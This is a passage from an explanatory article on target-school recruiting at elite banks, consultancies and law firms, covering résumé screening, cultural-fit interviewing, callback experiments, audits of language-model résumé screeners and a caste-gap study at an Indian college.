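# Target-school recruiting in consulting, finance and big technology, and what it implies for AI safety organizations

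## What target-school recruiting is

Target-school recruiting is the practice of hiring new graduates mainly from a short list of universities chosen in advance. The employer sends staff to those campuses to court and interview students, and gives everyone else far less attention. Investment banks, management consultancies and large law firms in the United States are best known for it, and large technology companies have used school lists too. Organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, recruit from many of the same universities, so they face the same question of how much an employer can infer from a school's name.

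Campus recruiting is old and ordinary. Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, recruited on campuses in the late 1800s, according to *Employer Screening Costs, Recruiting Strategies, and Labor Market Outcomes* (Weinstein, 2017). By 2014, about 77% of the 275 employers in one American survey interviewed on campus, and those interviews produced about 59% of their new hires. Unlike most employers, elite firms visit only a few campuses and rarely hire from anywhere else.

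Most of the evidence from inside firms comes from one sociologist, Lauren Rivera of Northwestern University. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people who hired for top banks, consultancies and law firms, forty from each industry, and spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at a firm she calls Holt Halliday. She published the results in *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (2011), *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) and the book *Pedigree* (2015). Her evidence is detailed but nearly twenty years old, and the fieldwork covers one firm hiring from one professional school. Some employers have since widened their lists of target schools, and some have recently gone back to short ones, as Fortune (2026) reported.

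### Core, target and non-target schools

A target school, in the broad sense, is any university where an employer actively recruits. Many firms also rank these schools. "Core" schools are the top tier and supply most of the hires. "Target" schools, in the narrower sense, are the tier below and supply fewer. Angelia Wilson (2015), reviewing *Pedigree*, describes them as places a firm might turn to if the core candidates fall short. Every other university is non-target. Minding the Campus' *Why Elite Students Get Elite Jobs*, another review of the book, adds that firms' ties to core schools go back decades and rest partly on habit.

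The lists are short, though estimates vary. Wilson speaks of "a few" schools in each tier, and a reviewer quoted by the publisher of *Pedigree* puts the total at "a double handful" of universities, law schools and business schools. Weinstein checked the websites of 39 prestigious finance and consulting firms for recruiting ties to about 350 universities and found ties in 6.2% of the possible firm-university pairs, or roughly twenty campuses for the average firm.

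The schools at the top hardly vary. A research summary carried by TaxProf Blog (2011) listed Harvard, Yale, Princeton, perhaps Stanford, and, for business students, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Law firms use a list of law schools, with Yale, Harvard, Stanford and, to a lesser extent, Columbia in the top group, according to the ABA Journal. Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey, is the usual example of a school that isn't on the list. The standing of schools between these extremes depends on the firm. Columbia was first-tier at some banks and second-tier at others, according to Firsthand's *Columbia and MIT are Second-Tier Schools, say Recruiters*.

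Jim Manzi, who spent about ten years in consulting and became a hiring partner, thought this picture far too narrow. In National Review's *How Elite Business Recruiting Really Works*, he named about 40 campuses where the Boston Consulting Group or Bain was holding presentations and interviews that year, including Michigan, Berkeley, Emory and Brigham Young. He also counted more than 500 graduates whom those two firms and McKinsey, the three leading strategy consultancies, had hired that year from ten business schools ranked below Harvard and Stanford, including 88 from Northwestern and 85 from Wharton. He wrote that this total was more than the three firms typically hire from Harvard and Stanford together.

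Manzi is right that access extends beyond four universities. But the forty schools he counts come from the combined lists of two firms, and a list of forty still leaves out most American colleges. His figures are also consistent with a two-tier list, since a firm can recruit at thirty schools and favor five of them.

Geography also affects which universities become targets. Weinstein compares Texas A&M with Pennsylvania State, two universities of similar size and selectivity. A Texas office that wants strong graduates from nearby will rank Texas A&M near the top of its list, while a Philadelphia office will rank Penn State much lower because it has many more selective universities within reach. This fits Manzi's forty, which include Texas A&M but not Penn State. So "target school" describes a university's relation to a particular employer, sometimes a particular office, and is a poor guide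 to the university's quality.

### A recruiting season

Firms begin the recruiting season by choosing campuses, and Rivera found that they usually base the choice on national prestige rankings. Consulting firms then assign each campus its own team of human resources staff and recent graduates of that university. Undergraduate and business-school recruiting run separately, with different staff.

Firms then hold presentations and dinners throughout the semester, fly in senior partners, and in some cases pay the university for access to its students. Some spend a million dollars a year on their core schools, according to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field* (2015). They pitch friendship as well as money. At one presentation, a managing partner of Holt Halliday promised recruits a "lifelong network of close friends."

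Students then submit résumés, mostly through the university's career office and in a standard format that has room for hobbies as well as jobs and grades. Any student at a listed campus may apply. The firm has already decided how many interviewers to send, which determines the number of interview slots. To fill its slots, one consulting firm that Weinstein describes had each member of its campus team rate every application on admissions-test scores, grades (adjusted for course difficulty), courses and activities, and then averaged the ratings. The team spent most of its time arguing about applicants who were neither obvious choices nor obvious rejections.

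In Manzi's similar account in National Review, three consultants, typically graduates of the school, score each file independently. Rivera's interviewees described a less formal process. Most of their firms had no standard scoring sheet, and busy professionals read résumés in trains and taxis, spending between ten seconds and four minutes on each. The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) quotes Rivera's passages on this in *How Elite Firms Hire*. Both accounts of the more formal process come from consulting, so Rivera's may be more accurate for banks and law firms.

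First-round interviews last 20 to 45 minutes. A candidate meets one or two employees in the campus career center or a nearby hotel, where the firm may see dozens of students back to back. Law firms keep the interview to an informal conversation. Banks add basic questions about finance, such as how to value a company. Consultancies add a "case", a made-up business problem that the candidate talks through for 20 to 30 minutes.

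Those who do well go on to a final round of three to six interviews in a row, either on campus or at the firm's office. Some firms hold more interviews than this. Manzi remembered two rounds on campus followed by a full day at the office with ten or more. At consultancies with offices across the country, candidates rank the cities where they would like to work. The application goes to the first-choice office, which can pursue it or pass it to the second choice. Offices the candidate did not rank seldom see it, because firms dislike paying for a long review that ends in a refused offer.

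Finally, a committee decides who gets an offer. Interviewers use their written impressions to argue for or against each candidate, and Rivera reports that committees typically give the interviews more weight than the résumé. The school's name therefore matters most earlier, when the firm chooses whom to interview. The people who accept offers start together as a class, and the firm trains them intensively because it assumes most arrive knowing little about the work.

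### Who does the judging

In these firms, the working bankers, lawyers and consultants who earn the revenue choose the recruits, and they fit recruiting around their client work. The human resources department mostly handles the logistics. Kellogg Insight quotes Rivera's description of her time there: "part secretaries, part maids, part therapists."

These interviewers have had very little training in interviewing, but they know the job. They may soon be working late with whoever they choose, so they have reason to care about the choice, and also to favor people whose company they would enjoy. Rivera found that many openly favored such people.

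### What happens to everyone else

A student at an unlisted university can still apply, but in consulting the application goes through a general page on the firm's website instead of to a campus team. Weinstein calls people who get an entry-level job that way "the exception and not the rule". TaxProf Blog quotes a manager at a top investment bank on what happens to a résumé from a university like Rutgers: "it pretty much goes into a black hole."

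Turning up in person helps less than applicants might hope. In a passage reproduced by Firsthand, one recruiter described an engineer from MIT who had heard about a career fair and came to New York to meet the firm. "God bless him for the effort," the recruiter said, before explaining that it wasn't going to work. Firms also run stalls at diversity fairs, which Rivera calls "false doors" in Kellogg Insight because the emphasis on school prestige shuts out most visitors. A personal referral does sometimes work. Someone inside the firm vouches for the applicant, and somebody then reads the file.

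So nobody scores most applications from non-target schools, which puts those applicants at a greater disadvantage than losing a few points would. As a result, the firm also collects almost no evidence on how they would have performed.

### Law firms, and other countries

Research on this subject tends to group law firms with banks and consultancies. Rivera does so because all three recruit on the same elite campuses in much the same way, serve the same large corporate clients, and ask new staff to work 65 hours or more a week. They also compete for the same people, since undergraduates at top universities often hesitate between banking, consulting and law school. All three pay extremely well. In figures Rivera collected around 2012, new lawyers earned roughly $175,000 to $330,000 in their first year, including bonuses, and new bankers with only a bachelor's degree earned $70,000 to $150,000.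 That was two to four times what graduates of the same universities earned in other jobs.

The work does differ between industries, which limits how far a finding about one applies to the others. New consultants do the most teamwork and have the most contact with clients, and new lawyers the least. Lawyers also do less quantitative analysis.

Milder forms of the same pattern appear outside the elite. Boston University's *Rhetoric or Reality?* describes a network of recruiting ties between 250 American colleges and 445 accounting firms, in which a few large players dominated the center and most of the rest had only a handful of links. In Britain, Wilson notes that most of the top London law firms in a study by Louise Ashley and Laura Empson would not recruit beyond the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities. Indian employers hire through placement seasons at the Indian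 Institutes of Technology and of Management. Large Japanese companies have long favored a few universities, led by Tokyo and Kyoto, and Chinese employers have often screened for universities on the government's 985 and 211 lists.

### Signal, human capital and predictive validity

A university's name could be useful to an employer for two reasons. One is that the university selects able people. Its admissions office has already compared thousands of applicants, and an employer that hires its students benefits from that work without having to repeat it. The name is then a signal, a visible trait that the employer uses to infer an ability it cannot see. A signal can be accurate even if the students learned nothing useful at the university. The other reason is that the university makes people more able, through hard courses, good teachers and clever classmates. Economists call skills acquired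 this way human capital.

Suppose Princeton admits two equally able students, and one enrolls while the other takes a scholarship at Rutgers. If Princeton's value to employers comes only from selecting able students, the two will be equally good hires four years later, and a firm that ignores Rutgers will miss one of them. If Princeton also teaches better, its value comes partly from selection and partly from teaching, and the Princeton graduate will be the stronger hire.

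The difference matters to an employer thinking of dropping its target-school list. If a degree from a listed school only signals general ability, a good test of that ability could replace it. Such a test would miss any job skills the university taught, but a test of the work itself would measure both.

The people Rivera interviewed mostly believed that elite universities select able students. In the passages Caplan quotes, many thought the teaching at the most elite universities "too abstract" or even "useless" compared with the practical courses at less elite ones, but they trusted the difficulty of getting in. That explains why they used the lists. Testing whether they were right requires data on how people perform once hired.

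Researchers usually judge a selection measure by its predictive validity, which is the correlation between people's scores when they were hired and a later measure of their job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. At 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the selection measure will perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in the job. If both scores and performance follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on scores then has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50% at a validity of 0. At 0.5, the chance is about 67%.

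Each validity figure applies to one measure and one kind of job. A reasoning test's high validity is not evidence that a school's name, or an interviewer's sense that a candidate would be good company, predicts job performance. A correlation between school and job performance also can't by itself distinguish good selection from good teaching, because both would raise it.

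## The university's name in résumé screening

Firms use a list of target schools to decide whose résumés to read carefully. The university's name matters again during that reading, because evaluators draw finer distinctions between schools than the list does. Rivera's *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* remains the closest study of how evaluators read résumés. She found that educational credentials were the criterion they used most, both in choosing where to recruit and in sorting applications.

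### How evaluators read a résumé

Her interviewees read each résumé from top to bottom. They typically skipped the transcript, and only about 15% said they looked at the cover letter. They usually had no scoring sheet, and each looked for the signals they personally considered best, so two colleagues could reject each other's favorites without breaking a rule.

Rivera said in 2019 that the most important factors at this stage were school prestige, grades, extracurricular activities and the selectivity of previous employers, with prestige far ahead of the rest, according to NYU Law's *Lauren Rivera questions meritocratic assumptions in Big Law hiring*. Evaluators set apart a "super-elite" of four or five universities. In the passages Caplan quotes, they did not consider Michigan or Berkeley prestigious, though both are among Manzi's forty campuses. If both accounts are right, a student could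 attend a school on Manzi's list and still be at a disadvantage in résumé screening because of its name.

Evaluators mostly treated grades as a minimum requirement, and a higher average beyond that helped little. Most evaluators did not think grades measured intelligence. They used them to compare students within one school and as evidence of character. One lawyer, for example, took good grades from a very competitive school as a sign that the applicant could cope with stress. The Chronicle of Higher Education turned this into the advice that a 3.7 with spectacular activities beats a 4.0, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours reproduced that advice in *The Chronicle of Higher Education on who gets ‘elite’ jobs* (2015). This is a journalist's interpretation of Rivera, and the figures shouldn't be taken as anyone's actual cut-off.

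Evaluators also screened applicants from super-elite universities on their extracurricular activities. They expected people with strong outside interests to be better company and more socially skilled, and they dismissed students who did nothing but study as "bookworms" or "nerds". Even at an investment bank, an investing club counted for less than a sport, because evaluators suspected that applicants had joined the club to impress them. They wanted varsity athletes, preferably national or Olympic champions, and had little interest in people who played casually on campus. Climbing Everest or Kilimanjaro impressed them, but they saw ordinary hiking as something "anyone could do".

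Elite universities choose students partly on activities like these, and Rivera describes the firms as using the same logic. Activities also cost money, and at the NYU event she said that parental income is the strongest predictor of whether a student takes part in structured activities, including varsity sports. So firms that screen on activities tend to reward the same students for the same accomplishments as the admissions office did.

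Client work may explain some of the preference for well-rounded people. One commenter on Caplan's post, who claimed to be a quantitative trader at a hedge fund, said they never read the activities section and cared instead about test scores and mathematics competitions. This is only one anonymous account, but it fits a job in which clients matter less and interviewers can set problems that have right answers.

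About a third of the evaluators did not use school prestige as a signal. Those who had attended top schools were more likely to use it, perhaps because people value the credentials they hold, or because they had spent years among students at those universities and had good reason to rate them highly. We can't tell from Rivera's interviews which explanation is right, but under either one an applicant's chances depend on who happens to read the application. Where alumni staff the campus team, as in consulting, applicants from the most prestigious schools are especially likely to get a reader who thinks highly of their school.

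Rivera's evidence has limits besides its age. Interviews record what evaluators say they do, but someone who reads a résumé in thirty seconds may not know which line determined their decision. She also watched real decisions, but all the candidates came from one school, so she never saw the firm choose between a candidate from a famous university and one from an obscure university. She didn't track how the recruits performed either. The study is therefore very good evidence of evaluators' reasons, but much weaker evidence of how much a school's name alone changes the outcome.

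### The argument from admissions

Spelled out as an argument, the evaluators' trust in the admissions office rests on four premises:

1. Top universities admit students through a rigorous contest.
2. The students who win it are more able than other students.
3. Ability is what the job requires.
4. A student who could have gone to a top university would have gone to one.

The first three give an employer a reason to prefer a Princeton graduate to an unknown applicant. The fourth counts against applicants from less famous universities, because the employer assumes that Princeton rejected a Rutgers graduate or would have. Some evaluators went further and treated attending a lesser-known university as a "choice" that showed poor judgment or a lack of foresight.

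The most selective American universities reject more than nine in ten applicants, but they don't choose on academic ability alone. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) compared applicants with the same test scores and found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely as middle-class children to attend one of twelve top private universities. Most of that gap came from admissions decisions, which favored recruited athletes, the children of alumni and applicants with strong non-academic records. A student admitted for rowing has the same university on the résumé as one admitted for mathematics, so an employer who screens by university name is relying on all of these preferences.

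On average, admission to the most elite universities clearly tracks ability, since test scores there are near the top of the national range. Rivera told her NYU audience that students at these schools are the wealthiest and not, "by any means", the smartest, but that still allows for overlap between the two groups.

Even if students at the top universities are better on average, most of the able students are elsewhere, because the top universities are small. Suppose that half of the 10,000 final-year students at the listed universities could do the job well, compared with 2% of the 1,000,000 at all the others. A student at a listed university is then 25 times as likely to be suitable, but 20,000 of the 25,000 suitable students are at other universities. A university's name can therefore be strong evidence about an applicant even when most suitable people studied elsewhere.

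The university's name is also several years out of date as evidence by the time an employer uses it, because admissions officers judged the applicant at seventeen. Rivera found that evaluators credited students with superior intellectual and moral qualities for having gained admission, regardless of how they performed there.

The evaluators only half believed that ability was what the job required. They marked applicants down as bookworms and preferred a mountaineer with slightly lower grades, which people who wanted ability above all would not do. Other studies address whether a graduate's university predicts job performance.

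The premise about choice is the weakest. *The Missing "One-Offs"* (Hoxby and Avery, 2013) found that the great majority of low-income American high-school students with top grades and test scores applied to no selective college, so none had rejected them. Other students win a place but turn it down for a scholarship elsewhere or to stay near a sick parent. An evaluator who assumes that people from less selective schools couldn't get into a better one or chose badly will be wrong about many of these people, most often the poorer ones.

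When a résumé reader has a minute and nothing better to go on, a famous university is still some evidence that an applicant is able. That justifies giving the name some extra weight, but the weight should shrink as the résumé provides better evidence. The consulting firm in Weinstein's account, for instance, asked for admissions-test scores, so its readers could already see one of the main numbers the admissions office had used.

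### Experiments with invented applicants

Graduates of famous universities differ from other applicants in many ways besides the university's name, so interviews and hiring records can't isolate the name's effect. Researchers instead send employers made-up applications that differ only in chosen details, then count callbacks, which are replies inviting the candidate to take the next step.

In *Discrimination in the Credential Society* (2015), S. Michael Gaddis used matched pairs of invented candidates to apply for 1,008 jobs on a national job-search website. Some had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke. Others had degrees from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, the University of California at Riverside or the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, which are respectable but less selective. Gaddis used first names to suggest each candidate's race. Employers responded to about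 18% of applications from white candidates with degrees from the elite universities and 11% from white candidates with degrees from the less selective ones. For Black candidates the rates were about 13% and just under 7%.

An elite degree raised the response rate by roughly half for white candidates and about doubled it for Black candidates. A racial gap remained, with Black graduates of Harvard, Stanford or Duke getting responses only about as often as white graduates of the less selective universities. When employers responded to Black candidates, the jobs also paid less and were less prestigious.

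These were ordinary advertised jobs, so we can't infer from the experiment how a top bank would have responded. In this broader market, the name gave candidates an advantage without shutting out those who lacked it, whereas Rivera describes firms that barely read applications from unlisted schools. The gap in callbacks may also understate how much employers value the degree, because an employer who admires a Harvard graduate may still not call if they expect the candidate to turn the job down.

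The nearest equivalent for elite employers is an experiment on law firms that tested the effect of social class instead of the school. In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) sent applications to 316 offices of large American law firms for summer jobs, which often lead to permanent offers. All the invented students had excellent records at law schools below the top tier, where students commonly have to approach these firms themselves. The applications differed only in their signs of class and gender. The higher-class candidate had the surname Cabot and listed sailing, polo and classical music. The lower-class candidate had the surname Clark, listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music, and had won an award for athletes on financial aid.

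*Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, published in Contexts, reports that higher-class men received callbacks from 16% of offices, lower-class women from 6%, higher-class women from about 4%, and lower-class men from about 1%. Around 79 offices received each version of the résumé, so the higher-class man got about thirteen callbacks and the lower-class man about one. The difference between the men is too large to attribute to chance, but the counts are too small to estimate its size precisely, and the difference between the women could easily be chance.

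To find out why, Rivera and Tilcsik surveyed 210 practicing lawyers and interviewed 20 who hired for large firms. The lawyers saw higher-class candidates of both sexes as better suited to the firms' culture and clients, a judgment that interviewers also make and call "fit". But they suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a demanding career, which cancelled those women's advantage.

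These results are evidence about the activities screen, not school prestige, because every candidate had the same academic record. They suggest that a few lines about leisure can matter a great deal even when they have no connection with legal work. An employer could drop its preference for certain universities and keep much of the class bias if it still considered applicants' leisure activities.

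### Language models as résumé readers

Many employers now use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for some of their résumé screening. Researchers can audit a model much as they audit an employer, by changing the university on a résumé and asking for a new score. They can repeat this thousands of times at little cost.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) used 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations. The researchers made 80 versions of each pair by changing the name and college, then had twelve models score the match between résumé and job from 1 to 10. The college affected scores in more occupations than race or gender did, but not in a consistent direction. Several of the older models scored graduates of historically Black colleges higher than Ivy League graduates with the same résumé.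 For an early Llama model, the gap was nearly half a point in one group of jobs. For GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the audit, the differences were close to zero. The audit therefore shows that some models reacted to the college, but not that they generally preferred prestigious ones. It also can't cleanly isolate the effect of prestige, because historically Black colleges and women's colleges carry information about race and gender.

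*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing four small models on applicants with identical credentials. To separate prestige from country, it used a prestigious and a little-known university in the United States (MIT and Framingham State) and a prestigious and a little-known one in poorer countries (the National Autonomous University of Mexico and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador). In scenarios about hiring research scientists, prestige added 0.16 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29). Across all five kinds of decision tested, MIT averaged 7.76, while the other three universities averaged between 7.45 and 7.53. Most of the "prestige effect" is thus an advantage for MIT, and the prestigious Mexican university scored almost no higher than Framingham State.

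They also ran an experiment that varied where the applicant had published. A paper in *Nature* added 1.94 points over one in a minor journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits, while MIT added 0.34 over Guayaquil. A journal's name is also a prestige signal, but it is attached to the applicant's own research, and a sensible person hiring a scientist would probably also give it more weight than the university.

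An extra 0.16 points will rarely get a weak applicant through, though it could change the order of two close ones. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured decisions directly, testing eleven models on pairs of cases that differed only in a marker of authority, such as a credential from MIT or from "State University". In hiring, the decision changed in 10.9% of pairs. Trivial edits to punctuation or wording changed about 5% of decisions, so perhaps half of the hiring reversals reflect the credential. The hiring figure rests on roughly 110 pairs, and the paper does not report how many reversals favored the more prestigious name.

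Models differed widely, even within one company. Across the benchmark's ten types of decision, swapping authority markers changed 10% of decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% by Claude Opus 4.6. An employer therefore can't infer much about its own screening tool from an average across models.

Prestige may affect models' judgments more in academic settings. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of simulated peer review, found that papers with low-prestige affiliations received lower quality scores in every field tested. The level of a degree seems to be a separate matter from the university that granted it. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate invented profiles of freelance software developers, without varying the university. Having a master's degree instead of a bachelor's made very little difference to the ratings, while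 skills and experience made a large difference.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same test of racial bias on fourteen models released over three years and found that the direction of the bias reversed between generations. Preferences about universities could change as easily. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem than favoritism: many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified of two candidates, so even a model that ignores the university may judge résumés poorly.

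Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy. They had the model copy the relevant facts into a fixed form, and an ordinary computer program, rather than the model, made the decision by applying a set rule to the form. In hiring, the share of decisions that changed with the credential fell to zero. This is partly by design, since a name can't affect a rule that has no place for it, and the method depends on the model filling in the form reliably. Across all types of decision, GPT-5.2 became less consistent with this method. But an employer who uses the form has to decide in advance whether the university should count and for how much, which most of the firms Rivera studied left to whoever was reading the résumé.

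## Polish and cultural fit in interviews

Interviewers at elite firms often say they are looking for "fit". People use that word for several different qualities, and evidence that one of them helps an employer is not evidence that the others do.

### Polish, cultural fit and work values

Polish, which some interviewers call presence, is the manner they think will reassure a client. One consultant told Rivera that it meant speaking in a way that earns trust and giving opinions respectfully but convincingly. Cultural fit is similarity to the firm's current employees in leisure pursuits, background and self-presentation. The same consultant described it as wanting a teammate who was comfortable to be around and fun when the work got hard. A former waiter with no interest in sport might be excellent with clients and still fail on fit at a firm full of rowers. Interviewers believed that a firm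 could teach polish but not fit.

Management researchers often use "fit" to mean a match between a person's values about work and the organization's. Someone who likes to work alone, for example, may be unhappy at a firm where every decision goes through a team. Rivera cites Jennifer Chatman's 1991 study of public accounting firms as evidence that such matches can improve satisfaction, performance and retention. But the interviewers Rivera studied usually meant how a candidate liked to spend time outside the office. If an employer cites research on fit to defend questions about skiing, that research is probably about work values.

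### How interviewers judged fit

Rivera asked her 120 evaluators to name and rank the criteria they used in interviews. Fit came first for 30 of the 40 in law, 26 of the 40 in banking and 16 of the 40 in consulting, or 60% overall. Polish was the next most common criterion, followed by analytical skill. If firms wanted fit because the job demands it, fit should matter most in consulting, where new hires do the most teamwork, and least in law, where they do the least.

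She describes three ways in which similarity helped a candidate. The most common, which 117 of the 120 evaluators mentioned, was that their firms made fit a formal criterion. Evaluators had to assess it when they read résumés and in both rounds of interviews. One consultant thought fit shouldn't count at all, but used it because the firm wanted it.

Many evaluators believed that their firm had a personality, such as sporty, intellectual, scrappy or country-club, and looked for candidates to match, so the same hobbies could help an applicant at one firm and lead to rejection at another. Rivera showed evaluators invented résumés, including one for "Blake", who listed lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a scrappy law firm turned Blake down, although he had good enough grades and relevant work experience, which few law students have. A manager at a more patrician investment bank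 chose him because of the lacrosse. A lawyer at another firm usually passed over anyone with a strong outside passion, because the people who worked there had none. At Holt Halliday, the firm Rivera observed, a manager argued against a candidate who was articulate and had done well on the case, because he thought the candidate's interest in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him too intellectual. The firm didn't invite the candidate back.

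In interviews, evaluators more often judged fit by whether they personally got on with the candidate, reasoning that if they did, their colleagues would too. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", which is whether they would want to be stuck in an airport with the candidate. They often tried to judge this during the first few minutes of small talk, after scanning the résumé for a shared sport or a familiar city.

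Similarity also affected how evaluators judged ability, because they used their own careers as a model of merit. Those who had earned high grades thought grades were important, while a lawyer with uneven first-year grades gave them little weight. A former college athlete ranked two athletes above candidates with higher grades, more prestigious schools and relevant experience. Some of these judgments drew on real knowledge. A banker who had studied at Yale knew that an odd-sounding major there was one of its toughest, but an interviewer from elsewhere might have thought it was easy. The habit occasionally helped outsiders. One lawyer who had finished top of the class at a less prestigious law school took the best graduates of such schools seriously, although most colleagues at the firm did not.

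The remaining process was emotional. Committees discuss so many candidates that each one needs an evaluator to argue for them, and evaluators argued for the people who excited them. Shared interests were among the strongest sources of that excitement. A banker who had run the New York marathon named a fellow runner as her best recent interviewee. Another banker admitted that he skipped the numerical questions with candidates he liked, because he didn't want to see them struggle and wanted to report that the interview had gone well. This is worse than ordinary favoritism because the committee reads a good report without knowing that he skipped part of the test.

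Rivera (2015) examines this last process more closely in *Go with Your Gut*, arguing that interviewers treat their own excitement as a measure of the candidate and tracing the phases of a conversation in which gaining or losing it matters most. Nearly 80% of evaluators brought up their emotions without prompting, according to her adaptation of the article for La Vie des idées. Both articles draw on the same interviews, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Some separate support comes from the Stanford psychologists Jeanne Tsai and Lucy Zhang Bencharit, who found that American employers tended to favor excited candidates over calm ones, as Stanford News reported. Some cultures value calm more highly, so an applicant who behaves as a good candidate should at home may seem unenthusiastic to an American interviewer.

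Rivera set out to study gender and turned to similarity only after noticing how often evaluators brought it up, so her questions are less likely to have prompted those answers. She acknowledges, though, that her own Ivy League education may have encouraged people to emphasize high-status hobbies. She couldn't sit in on interviews at Holt, so she learned about them by talking to evaluators afterwards and watching the committee argue.

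She also considered whether interviewers used shared culture as a cover for preferring people of their own race or sex. Most interviews paired white people with white people and men with men, and shared interests still mattered within those pairs. At Holt, women and minority applicants got offers at higher rates than white and male applicants. This is good evidence that cultural fit is a separate preference, though it doesn't rule out racial or sex discrimination at other firms.

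At Holt, nothing on candidates' résumés predicted their interview scores or whether they got an offer. This suggests that interviewers were responding to something the résumé didn't capture. But it doesn't show that the résumé was irrelevant to getting hired, because these candidates all came from one elite professional school and the firm had already screened their résumés. The differences that remain within such a group are small and predict less, an effect known as range restriction. Without records of how the recruits later performed, we also can't tell whether the interviewers had found talent that the résumés missed or just people whose company they enjoyed.

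### What case questions change

Consulting interviews include a case, a business problem for the candidate to solve, so interviewers have more than conversation to judge, and they find a very bad answer hard to overlook. One consultant told Rivera that a candidate who was a perfect fit but "absolutely bombed the case" was out. Rivera thinks the case is why consultants put fit first less often than lawyers, whose interviews consisted entirely of informal conversation.

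Her explanation is plausible, and it agrees with wider research on structured interviews, in which every candidate faces the same questions and scoring. But consulting is also more quantitative than law, so consultants might care more about analysis regardless of the interview format. Banking interviews include a few basic finance questions, and banking falls between consulting and law in how much interviewers value fit, as both explanations would predict. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study a firm that changed its interview format while the work stayed the same.

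Even though their interviews included a case, 40% of consultants ranked fit first. Many used the case to screen out weak candidates and chose among the rest by fit. Fit could also make up for a mediocre case. One manager advanced such a candidate to the second round and wrote on the form that he would "quickly become everyone's best friend". Because the firms still required interviewers to judge fit, a good technical question could reduce the influence of that judgment but not eliminate it.

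Similarity also influenced how interviewers marked the case. A consulting director observed that interviewers preferred candidates who solved problems the way they did themselves, whether by quick arithmetic or by intuition. An employer could reduce this bias by agreeing in advance what a good answer contains. Adding a harder question wouldn't help much if each interviewer still chose which kind of cleverness to reward.

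### Where the gap arises: an Indian college

Rivera's interviews don't show how much these preferences affect who gets hired. Shukla (2024), in *Making the Elite*, measured something close to this using recruitment records from an elite Indian college. The records cover four years and about 1,000 jobs, most of them at multinational companies, which recruit on campus much as American firms do at their target schools. About half of the 4,164 students came from castes (hereditary social groups) that the government classes as disadvantaged.

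Graduates from these castes earned about 23% less in their first jobs than their classmates. After Shukla adjusted for grades, entrance-exam scores, work experience and other skills, the gap was about 10%. Each job paid the same salary to everyone with the same degree, so the gap came from who got which job.

Every employer screened applicants in four rounds. Recruiters first read the applications, usually considering grades. Applicants then took a written test, often in coding or business cases. Next, 30 to 35 students debated a general topic, such as whether social media is good or bad, while recruiters watched how they spoke, behaved and worked together. The last round was a personal interview with no technical questions. The table gives the average pass rate in each round and the difference caste made among otherwise similar students.

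| Round | Average pass rate | Gap for disadvantaged castes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Application reading | 60% | −0.3 |
| Written test | 81% | 0.0 |
| Group debate | 26% | −0.1 |
| Personal interview | 26% | −29.4 |

Caste made almost no difference before the personal interview, but at that stage the gap in offer rates was 29 percentage points, around an average of 26%. If the two groups of interviewees were equal in size, about 41% of advantaged-caste interviews led to an offer, compared with about 11% of the others. (Shukla's "115% less likely" is the gap divided by the average pass rate, not a probability.) About 90% of the adjusted earnings gap also appeared between the interview and the offer. In an earlier version of the paper, Shukla (2022) estimated that employers valued an advantaged caste as much as an increase of one standard deviation in college grades.

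An experiment with invented résumés would have missed nearly all of this, because such experiments end at the callback. Recruiters used the debate round to judge communication, manner and confidence, which make up much of what interviewers elsewhere call polish, and caste made no difference to the result. The gap appeared only when recruiters talked with students personally. A debate is an imperfect test of how someone would handle a client, but the debate results make it harder to attribute the gap to poor social skills.

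Shukla favors the explanation that employers infer caste from the conversation and then penalize it. About 85% of the students had surnames that did not clearly indicate caste, but talk about family, neighborhood and hobbies often does. Among the few with revealing surnames, a gap appeared as early as the application round, which supports this explanation.

Shukla had no interview transcripts, so the study can't show which part of the interview hurt candidates' chances. Evidence on what interviewers ask comes from other work, including Jodhka and Newman's *In the Name of Globalisation*, for which researchers spoke to human resources managers at 25 large firms around Delhi in 2005 and 2006. These managers agreed that questions about family background were important, and one reasoned that a good person comes from a good and educated family. The sample was small and limited to firms the researchers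 could reach, and it predates Shukla's data. Shukla's data can't show whether employers penalized caste itself, family background, or the manners and tastes that go with it.

Shukla also lacked students' scores from the earlier rounds. Recruiters might have weighed all the evidence at the end and rejected people who had barely passed those rounds. But if students from disadvantaged castes had barely been passing, they should have failed the early rounds more often at the employers that cut the most applicants, and they did not. Firms also often held a single interview for several jobs, while Shukla counts each job separately. The 38,000 interview outcomes in the data therefore come from fewer interviews, so the estimate is less precise than 38,000 separate interviews would make it.

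### Does fit keep people from leaving?

Firms select on fit to retain staff as well as to please interviewers. Most recruits leave within four years, many within two, and managers told Rivera that people who fit in would enjoy the job more and stay longer.

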